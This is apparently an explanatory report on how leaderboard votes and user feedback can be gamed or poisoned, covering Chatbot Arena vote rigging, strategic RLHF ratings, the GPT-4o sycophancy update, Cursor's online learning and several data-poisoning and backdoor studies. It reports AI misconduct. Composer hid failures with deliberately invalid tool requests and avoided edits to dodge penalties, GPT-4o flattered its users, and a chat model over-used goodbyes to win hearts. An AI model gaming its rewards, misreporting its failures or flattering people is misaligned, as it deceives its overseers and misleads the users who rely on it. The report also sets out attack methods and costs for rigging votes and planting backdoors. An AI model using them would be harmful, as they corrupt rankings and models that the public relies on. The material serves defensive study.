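Chatbot Arena avoids that mismatch because its visitors judge chatbots' own answers. The research group LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley launched it in May 2023. According to LMSYS (2024), it soon had more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. It has since become a company called Arena. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October and that it claims tens of millions of visitors a month.

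A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two randomly chosen models, whose names are hidden. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

The leading scores are very close. In late November 2026, according to IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula, Carbon would win only about 51% of the votes between them. Two points separated seventh place from tenth. IT之家 notes that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, but it still announced the third-place model in its headline. A high rank is good publicity, so a company has a reason to cheat even for a few points.

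### When voters can recognise a model

Anonymity is Chatbot Arena's main defence against vote manipulation. Fans of a model can't easily vote for it if they don't know which answer it wrote, and votes cast after the names appear don't count. But models' answers have recognisable patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that it was possible to tell whether an answer came from a chosen model more than 95% of the time. A developer would probably find its own model the easiest to recognise.

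They then added false votes to an offline copy of the site with 1,670,250 real votes. They assumed that the site had no defences and that the attacker voted only after spotting the target model. The table shows some of the results.

| Change in the target's place | False votes | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
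| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Roughly a thousand votes could therefore make a visible difference. But the target came up so rarely that the attacker had to submit about 60 prompts for each useful vote. A limit on prompts would be a bigger obstacle than a limit on votes. The site said it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

These estimates are probably still roughly right. The top five models in the simulation had between 14,514 and 77,509 votes each. In September 2026, IT之家 reported 27,189 votes for the first-place model and 72,099 for the second-place model.

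New models are easier targets because they have fewer votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, though most get more. Suppose a new model has won 500 of its first 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength. If somebody adds 100 false votes for it and nothing else changes, its score rises by 400 × log₁₀(600/500), or about 32 points. That is most of the gap between first and eighteenth place in November. The same 100 votes would add half a point to a model with 72,000 votes. Arena may also show new models more often, which would reduce the number of prompts an attacker needs.

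### Moving a model without voting on it

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. It exploits the fact that the formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score.

Suppose model T has only faced model Y and has won three-quarters of those votes. The formula places T 191 points above Y. If false votes against other models raise Y by 20 points, T also rises by 20 without any new votes on T. Real models have faced many opponents, so the effect is weaker and more spread out. But the attacker can use almost every comparison, instead of only the roughly one in a hundred that includes the target.

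Min and colleagues found that adding a few hundred false votes to about 1.7 million historical ones could improve a model's ranking. Their count includes every comparison the attacker took part in, while Huang and colleagues' figure of a thousand votes does not. Counted the same way, Huang and colleagues' earlier attack needed at least 10,000 comparisons to gain a single place.

An attacker casting 20,000 false votes raised the target model by four places on average when voting only on pairs that included it, and by about ten when voting on every pair. In one test, a model in 92nd place gained five or six places even though it never appeared in the attacker's comparisons. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users hardly reduced the effect. Those tests gave the attacker the models' names. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where software had to guess the names, the average gain was three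 to five places.

### Logins, limits and odd voters

Huang and colleagues told the site about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted it the following month. The site already blocked bots, limited how much each visitor could do and looked for suspicious voters. By early 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, tests meant to distinguish people from programs. Some of the people who ran the site co-wrote Huang and colleagues' paper, so they helped assess their own defences, just as X's staff helped assess Community Notes.

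Huang and colleagues divide the price of an attack into three parts:

cost = (N / m) × price of an account + N × cost of each action + cost of learning to recognise the target

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number each account may take. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are practically free, so the total is at most $440. Logins make accounts more expensive, rate limits force the attacker to use more accounts, and CAPTCHAs add to the cost of each action.

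Huang and colleagues conclude that these measures raise the cost substantially, but that depends on the settings. If each account costs a dollar and may submit 100 prompts, moving a model from second place to first would take 450 accounts, and the attack would cost $890 instead of $440. The increase might deter an individual, but not a company that has spent millions of dollars on a model.

Ignoring repeated prompts could make more difference. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to spend about $2.20 per new prompt preparing to recognise the target's answer, or $99,000 for the same attack. But Min and colleagues' software worked well enough on prompts it hadn't trained on, so the cost may be far lower.

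The test for suspicious voters compares each person's choices with those of ordinary users and flags anyone whose record would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This catches an attacker who favours one model and otherwise votes at random, but not one who follows the public ranking on the other pairs. The site could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone copying them would stand out, but larger alterations would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Min and colleagues cut the detection rate for one version of their attack to 20% by mixing in ordinary votes, and kept more than 85% of the attack's gain.

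They also tried throwing out votes that strongly contradicted the existing scores. At the strictest setting, the target still rose six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Like metamoderation on Slashdot, this filter can penalise honest people who disagree with the majority.

Arena doesn't ration votes as Slashdot did. According to its *FAQ*, visitors can submit as many prompts and votes as they like, and accounts are free. Arena may still limit activity that looks automated, but a patient group of real people would have little trouble taking part. An influence limiter would give new accounts less power, but Arena has nothing to check their votes against later. Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the result.

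### From the ranking to the models

False votes on Arena can also affect the models themselves. Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models. It also publishes some of its prompts and votes, which any developer can use for training. It's hard to say how much developers rely on the votes.

Votes can also influence a product without being used for training. Developers may test several versions of a model under code names and then choose which to release. A brigade that consistently favoured one version could help get it released to millions of people. Arena's business is now selling evaluations to developers, so they presumably take the results seriously.

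### When honest raters exaggerate

People who sincerely want a better model may also have a reason to rate dishonestly. Suppose Ann cares only about how thorough an answer is, and Ben only about how friendly it is. Answer A scores 0.5 for both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 for thoroughness and 0 for friendliness. If both rate honestly, their total satisfaction is 1 with A and 0.75 with B, so the software chooses A.

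If Ann pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes thoroughness, her reported satisfaction with A falls to 0. A's total is then 0.5, and B wins with 0.75. Ann's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

This example comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else does. The researchers proved that any strategyproof method with k raters will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the greatest possible total satisfaction, which is 1% with 100 raters.

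The proof builds on a 1970s theorem about elections. When there are more than two options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or ignore all but two of the options. A rule may also choose at random between rules of these two kinds, for example by picking a random voter to decide.

Suppose 100 raters each have a favourite answer that nobody else likes, and they all like the same second answer almost as much. Letting a random rater choose gives nobody a reason to lie, but the result pleases only that rater. The second answer would please nearly everyone, but finding it requires asking raters how much they like their second choice, and some could gain by pretending to hate it.

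A strategyproof method can therefore lose the ability to find a compromise. The loss is this large only in the worst case, a qualification missing from the paper's abstract. If all the raters want the same thing, letting one of them decide does no harm. But bridging is meant to find compromises between people who disagree, so a bridging system can't be completely immune to strategic ratings.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is nearly strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each quality of an answer, then uses the median across raters. If five raters value friendliness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 500, the average jumps to 102 but the median stays at 3. Raters may still gain by lying because the estimates are uncertain, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater supplies four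 times as many comparisons.

This works only under the strong assumptions that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the model can change each quality without affecting the others. The median is also taken over accounts, so somebody with enough sockpuppets can still move it. The software needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate that person's preferences, but in the Chatbot Arena records that Huang and colleagues used, 477,322 people had cast an average of 3.5 votes each.

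## ChatGPT and Cursor: products trained on their users' reactions

People visit Chatbot Arena to judge chatbots, but most people who use ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor are trying to get something else done. The companies behind both products have trained their models on the reactions these users leave along the way. In April 2025, this training probably helped make ChatGPT flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o update

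OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using several reward signals that scored its answers on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users would like them. The model's behaviour depended heavily on how much weight OpenAI gave each signal.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

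OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward makes up 40% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Training would then favour the flattering answer, even though the honest one scores higher on the primary reward.

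OpenAI found that the new model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some relied on it for very personal advice.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published later the same week, attributed it to several changes and called this an early assessment. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

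### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

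Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both largely measured user approval. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how people used the product, and a model that has learned to win approval should do well on those measures. The expert testers could have provided a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the users' ratings.

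None of this required a brigade. Ordinary users seem to have rated sincerely, and many people enjoy being told that they are right. When a brigade casts false votes, a developer can hope to find them or outvote them with honest ones. Searching for fake accounts wouldn't have fixed this problem, and collecting more of these ratings would only have reinforced the reward model's high scores for agreement.

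OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, 28 April, they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

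OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Hearts, goodbyes and long-term satisfaction

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows in more detail how training on users' approval can make a model less helpful. The version that received 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a separate reward model. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts and scored about 4% lower on helpfulness.

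Han and colleagues found that the model had also started saying goodbye too often. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. When one user kept typing gibberish, the model said goodbye after each message. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

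The reward model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that caused this, but it helped only marginally, and heavier filtering might have introduced new biases. Correcting for thousands of sincere reactions that share the same bias is much harder than filtering out an abusive message.

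OpenAI's plan to focus on long-term satisfaction could help, but long-term satisfaction is difficult to train on. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of their messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day. But they warn that whether people come back is much harder to predict from a model's answers than whether they leave a heart. People might also keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

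### Praise and complaints in chat logs

When people type a reaction, they often explain what they liked or disliked. Liu and colleagues looked for such remarks in two public collections of chats, one from Chatbot Arena and the other, WildChat, from people who let researchers record their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models. Liu's team read 109 conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was negative, such as a correction or a second attempt at explaining the request.

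Praise was also a questionable sign of good behaviour. In a larger sample, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised answers in the Arena collection were responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further. If a developer rewarded every praised answer, a person who only wanted to jailbreak their own conversation could make the model slightly less safe for everyone.

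These differences were small, and the larger sample relied on software to find the feedback. In a test on complete conversations, the software found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. The two collections also differed. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written on average, possibly because users with a clear, difficult request were pleased when the model handled it well. Praise from people doing real work may therefore be more useful than praise from people testing a chatbot's limits.

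Training on praise and complaints had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used KTO to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely in two small models. On a test of difficult questions, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the Arena chats and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. The other model's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 after training on WildChat but hardly changed after training on the Arena chats.

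### Removing what a model has learned

OpenAI could undo its update quickly because it still had the previous version. Unlike a revert on Wikipedia, restoring the checkpoint also discarded any improvements in the April update that were unrelated to the flattery. This loss was fairly small after four days, but it would have been larger if OpenAI had trained several more updates on top of the faulty one.

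Researchers have therefore tried to remove the influence of particular training examples, a goal called machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without those examples. Many methods called "unlearning" only stop a model from giving certain answers. Rewording the question or training the model a little more can often bring those answers back. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt also changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

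Ratings also affect answers that nobody rated. Suppose a model is trained on ratings of its comments on people's poems and learns to flatter the poets. A developer might stop it from flattering poets and still find that it praises terrible business plans.

Exact removal is possible if the developer has prepared for it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the other settings needed to repeat a training run exactly. To remove examples, the software goes back to a checkpoint from before any of them was used in training, then repeats the rest of the training with blanks in their place. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run that had also ignored those examples.

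This often takes nearly as long as repeating the whole run. If m unwanted examples are scattered at random, the developer must on average repeat at least this share of the training:

share repeated ≈ m / (m + 1)

Removing one example means repeating about half of the training, and removing 20 means repeating about 95%. Removing 40 scattered false votes would mean repeating almost 98%. In the test on the larger model, removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Removing a brigade's votes would be much quicker if they had appeared only near the end of training.

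In online learning, false votes also affect later feedback, because users are then reacting to the contaminated model's answers. A developer can repeat the training without the false votes, but can't tell from the remaining feedback how people would have reacted to a clean model.

Approximate unlearning methods often need less computation. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses saved checkpoints to estimate how particular examples changed a model, then counteracts the change. It often outperformed other unlearning methods. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a defence on summarisation models that copied more of the original text because 10% of their training data was poisoned. The defence estimated which examples were responsible and trained the models in the opposite direction on them. This took 28 minutes in total and reversed some of the change.

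Preferences are harder to unlearn because they compare two answers, while a chat model writes only one at a time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, address this by correcting the reward model first. They start with a bad answer, find the comparisons that seem to have led to it, and make the reward model unlearn them. They then use the corrected reward model to retrain the chat model on the prompts it had answered badly, and try to keep its other answers much the same. This can improve answers already identified as bad, but it doesn't guarantee that the comparisons no longer influence other answers.

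These methods probably wouldn't have helped much with GPT-4o, because they require the developer to know which examples or answers were bad. OpenAI had many sincere ratings, most of which would have looked reasonable on their own. Changing how much the ratings counted would have been a more direct solution.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor updates its models much more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues. In March 2026, Cursor described how it had extended online learning from Tab to the larger Composer model. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from people using the current version. The system converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights, and Cursor releases the updated model if it does well in automatic tests.

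Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The first two figures are probably relative changes, since the change in speed must be. If users had kept 80 of every 100 edits before, they would now keep about 82. These gains are modest, but they could add up if later rounds of training produce more.

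The automatic tests give Cursor a check that doesn't depend on the users whose reactions it trains on. One of them, CursorBench, contains tasks from the company's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures code quality and efficiency as well as whether the code works. An outside group can't raise a bad checkpoint's CursorBench score by voting for it, but the benchmark might miss a problem that appears only with one unusual programming library.

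Only part of Composer's training relies on Cursor's customers. The technical report also describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with extra rewards for qualities such as good communication and coding style. Staff watched for strange habits and sometimes added a reward to correct them. For example, the model at one point began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

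*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by the outside team RLinf, describes an attempt to reproduce the method behind Tab. Its system counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had another AI model score the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above that of a related model more than 20 times its size. But the AI model that scored suggestions during training also scored the final test, so the result doesn't show that programmers would like the suggestions. OpenAI's A/B test had a similar weakness.

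### Do real users expose cheating?

Composer found two ways to exploit its rewards. One involved the requests it makes to read a file or run a command, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally filtered out examples with invalid requests, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. This hid the failure and avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

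The second exploit was harder to spot. Composer could lose points for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. A good programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear, so any single question could look sensible. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

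Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain or delete what the model wrote if they don't get it, so the developer can treat their reactions as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly reflects what users want, raising it must make the model better.

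This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer often finds out within minutes that a function doesn't work, while somebody who receives flattering advice may never discover that it was bad. But users can expose only the problems they notice. Code with a hidden security flaw may run well and stay in a project for years, and Cursor's system would probably count it as a success. Cursor found the second exploit because it was monitoring how often the model made edits. The argument also depends on the feedback reflecting what people want, which is the main difficulty, since OpenAI believed that its ratings did so too.

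The argument also assumes that users are trying to get something done. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss malicious users, who could accept bad suggestions in a throwaway project to make the model repeat them elsewhere. A few such people would struggle to influence a batch of several billion tokens. They might have more influence if Cursor carries out its plan to adapt Composer to particular organisations or types of work, because each version would learn from fewer people.

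Cursor also expects feedback to become less frequent as its models take on longer tasks. Users now usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. In future, they may return only every few hours to judge finished work. Their judgments should be more informative, but each one, whether honest or dishonest, might also have more influence on the model.

### Training on misleading comments

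In November 2026, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested what happens when an AI agent gets bad feedback on its work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as analysing a set of files and writing a report. The researchers used another model to play the user, who gave one score and one written comment on each task. Their training method has five steps:

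1. The agent completes a task and receives the feedback.
2. A fixed copy of the original model reads the task, the agent's work and the feedback, and writes a marking scheme.
3. The agent tries the same task seven more times in separate copies of the workspace.
4. The fixed copy marks these attempts using the scheme, without seeing the feedback again.
5. Training makes the attempts with higher marks more likely.

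In the harshest test, the simulated user had an 80% chance of writing a deliberately misleading comment on each task. After training on 320 tasks, the agent's score on a separate set of tasks rose from 21.30 to 28.95 out of 100. A version trained without any feedback scored 28.23. The 0.72-point gap between the two trained versions is too small to mean much, since two runs of the full method with honest feedback differed by almost as much.

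A separate analysis of 100 tasks suggests why the false comments did so little damage. Tan and colleagues compared the fixed copy's ranking of the seven attempts with their ranking under the true marking scheme. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.82 with honest feedback, 0.68 with none, and 0.67 with false feedback. False comments therefore removed the benefit of feedback but made the marking hardly any worse than no feedback did. The fixed copy could still read the task and the files, which limited how far a comment could mislead it.

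This attack was fairly mild because the simulated user's scores stayed accurate even when the comments were misleading, whereas a real troll could falsify both. The comments also weren't coordinated to teach the agent one particular thing. The method works best when the task gives the marker something to check a comment against. The marker can check whether a spreadsheet's totals are right, but there may be no such test for an opinion on somebody's business plan.

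## Feedback poisoning experiments: what a few accounts can teach a model

The misleading comments in Tan and colleagues' test had no common goal. An organised group would direct all its feedback towards one goal, such as making a chatbot repeat a false claim about a company. Researchers have tested whether such a campaign works by mixing false feedback into the training data for their own copies of models, rather than by attacking live products.

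### Attackers who could edit the data

Early experiments gave the attacker access to the stored preference data. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because companies often charge by length. They reversed 5% of the labels in a preference dataset, concentrating on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer. The resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on unaltered labels for 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the researchers reversed labels at random.

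In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead added new comparisons in which the winning answer praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. The additions equalled between 1% and 5% of the original data. About 80–95% of the time, the resulting reward model scored these answers above the ones people had preferred. One of the two datasets came from Reddit, where votes had determined which reply counted as better. People who coordinate their votes on Reddit could therefore, in principle, influence a chatbot without using it.

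Both attacks needed more control over the training data than a chatbot's users have. Wang and colleagues could search the whole collection for the most useful labels to reverse, and Baumgärtner and colleagues supplied the answers as well as the votes.

### Choosing the question and judging the answer

Hillel and colleagues limited their attacker to asking questions and voting on the answers. Such a user still has some control over what the model says, because chatbots don't always give the same answer and the wording of a request affects which answers are likely. Someone who wants to spread a false claim can word a question so that the model sometimes makes the claim, then upvote only those answers. If the developer trains on that feedback, the model may become more likely to make the claim when other people ask ordinary questions about the subject.

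GPT-5 produced the attacker's preferred answer 43% of the time, and two smaller models did so 47% and 68% of the time. An attacker who wanted 100 such answers to reward would need about 150 to 230 requests, which one patient person could make in a few days.

The attack works because the same person supplies the question and judges the answer. Slashdot didn't let moderators vote in discussions where they had posted, but users who click a thumbs-up button are usually rating their own conversations. Users can also distort preference data without voting dishonestly, by choosing which questions to ask. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that someone could help a model on Chatbot Arena by submitting prompts only in the language where it does best against other models.

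### What the small models learned

Most of Hillel and colleagues' experiments used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. The main training sets had 2,000 examples, with 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers trained the model with KTO, which uses single answers marked good or bad.

They then tested the model without the attacker's special wording. In one test, it had to choose between a false answer and a sound one. In the other, it answered an open question, and another model judged whether the answer contained the attacker's claim.

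| Subject of the false feedback | False answer chosen from two options | Effect on free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's wording | Model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Model kept to its original answers |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The results for the invented animal are less dramatic than they look, because random guessing would produce the false answer 50% of the time. The false feedback mostly made the model uncertain about something it had previously got right 95% of the time. The result for financial news is stronger, with the model choosing false claims, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 (an index of American shares), about four times out of five. But it already chose such claims a third of the time before the feedback,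 so it was easier to mislead.

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that kind of test before a release would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Hillel and colleagues also put false answers to ordinary questions directly into the training data, which a normal user can't do. The model then chose the false claims 97% of the time and produced them in 93% of its free-form answers. Preference training can evidently teach a model false facts, not just a writing style. The normal user's attack was weaker because it relied on oddly worded requests.

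### Choosing a false claim and making one

People usually ask chatbots open questions, so the free-form results matter more in practice. The invented facts and false news mostly did not appear in these answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Very few attackers could supply half the feedback a popular product receives.

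*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different attack. The researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons used to train two models with DPO, to make them express a negative view of AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write the preferred answer.

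For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a particular true answer and a 0.1% chance of writing a false one. If training cuts the true answer's chance to 0.05% and leaves the false one's unchanged, the model will favour the false answer by two to one when those are the only options. When it can write anything, it will still write the false answer only once in a thousand attempts.

DPO also weakened Hillel and colleagues' own attack. They call its effects comparable to those under KTO, but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free-form answers. The comparison with 65% under KTO suggests that the choice of training method matters a lot, at least in this setup.

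The exception was insecure code. The attacker rewarded programs that connected to a website without checking its security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the feedback worked better here because it reinforced something the model could already do, whereas the false facts had to override what it had already learned. This is probably their most worrying result, because Cursor's users could easily miss such a flaw.

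The experiments covered only a few subjects and used small open-weight models. The researchers tested whether GPT-5 would produce the attacker's answers, but never trained it. They didn't test any defences. Commercial developers may filter feedback in ways they don't disclose, so nobody outside those companies knows how well the attack would work on their products.

### Why honest feedback may not dilute the attack

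A few bad users can mislead a model even when honest users far outnumber them. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time. Across their tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

A simplified calculation helps explain this. Their software updated the model's weights after every 33 examples, so it made about 30 updates with 1,000 examples and about 300 with 10,000. In both cases, 100 poisoned examples contributed as much as three full updates. Adding honest examples increased the number of updates but didn't reduce that contribution. The extra examples would have helped only if they had pushed the model back towards the truth about the attacker's subject, and most were about something else.

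The larger study of this effect, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), used other kinds of training data. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught them to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Adding 100 documents didn't work, but adding 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text made up only 0.00016% of the total.

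Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model on example answers to make it obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Despite these results, honest users should make common subjects harder to poison. A trigger phrase, by contrast, appears in hardly any normal text, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the attacker teaches about it. Feedback about an invented animal is similar, because no honest user asks about it. Suppose instead that one honest rating in 2,000 is about the attacker's subject, and the attacker submits 100 false ratings. Among 10,000 honest ratings, only five would oppose the attacker. Among two million, 1,000 would, and the attacker would be in a clear minority. The success of poisoning therefore depends on the attacker's share of the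 feedback on that subject, which may be very large even when their share of all feedback is tiny.

Other work also suggests that poisoning without a trigger takes more effort. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models produce harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger by poisoning just 0.5% of a preference collection, or about 212 comparisons. They found the most influential comparisons using a model they had trained on the clean data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. When they chose comparisons at random, they had to poison 4–5% of the collection. Attacks without a trigger were much weaker, even with carefully chosen comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites theoretical work showing that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them.

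### How many accounts, and for how long

*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many accounts an attacker would need to poison a coding assistant that learns from its users' corrections. This attacker has more control than the one in Hillel and colleagues' study because users can edit the code before the system learns from it. The researchers had no real feedback, so they trained a model on public code instead, in five rounds.

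Poisoning nine of the 85,082 examples in the last round was enough to plant a hidden behaviour. In the most successful case, the model suggested an outdated, insecure method 69% of the time when asked to set up a secure connection. Two other behaviours, showing an advertisement and installing a fake software library, appeared 21% and 29% of the time. Sun and colleagues calculated that about ten malicious accounts could manipulate a service with 100,000 users who share their data, if everyone contributed equally. They assumed that the attacker needs a fixed share of the feedback. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, the attacker wouldn't need more accounts as the service grew.

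The effect didn't always last. When the researchers poisoned 0.01% of the first round instead, the model suggested the insecure method 79% of the time at first, 32% after a round of clean training, and never after another. When they poisoned 1%, it still did so 96% of the time after four clean rounds. Repeating the attack revived behaviours that had faded. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further clean training slowly weakened the behaviours they had planted. Frequent updates on honest feedback may therefore help remove the effects of an attack, but an attacker who keeps coming back could gain the lasting control that defines capture.

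### Detecting poisoned examples

Filters have mostly done badly against these attacks. Sun and colleagues tried three existing detection methods after poisoning 1% of the data. The most sensitive method removed at most 55% of the inserted text and also flagged about 46% of the clean material. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that methods developed to spot poisoned images also failed to separate their poisoned comparisons from clean ones.

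More recent filters have also performed poorly, though in tests with example answers instead of preferences. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack succeeded 56% of the time without a defence. Word filters and language models acting as judges only reduced this to 48–53%. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack that makes a model reveal text contributed by other users. With 50 poisoned examples, one model revealed such text almost word for word 3.7 times as often, and the best filter missed most of the poisoned examples.

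Removing near-duplicates seems a more promising way to stop one person from submitting the same claim 100 times, but the attack on Sun and colleagues' system succeeded even though the system removed pieces of code that were at least 85% similar. An attacker can get past such a filter by putting the same bad line into programs that are otherwise different. A good filter might catch the few claims that Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker repeated with small variations, but they didn't test one. Varying the wording of the requests didn't weaken their attack.

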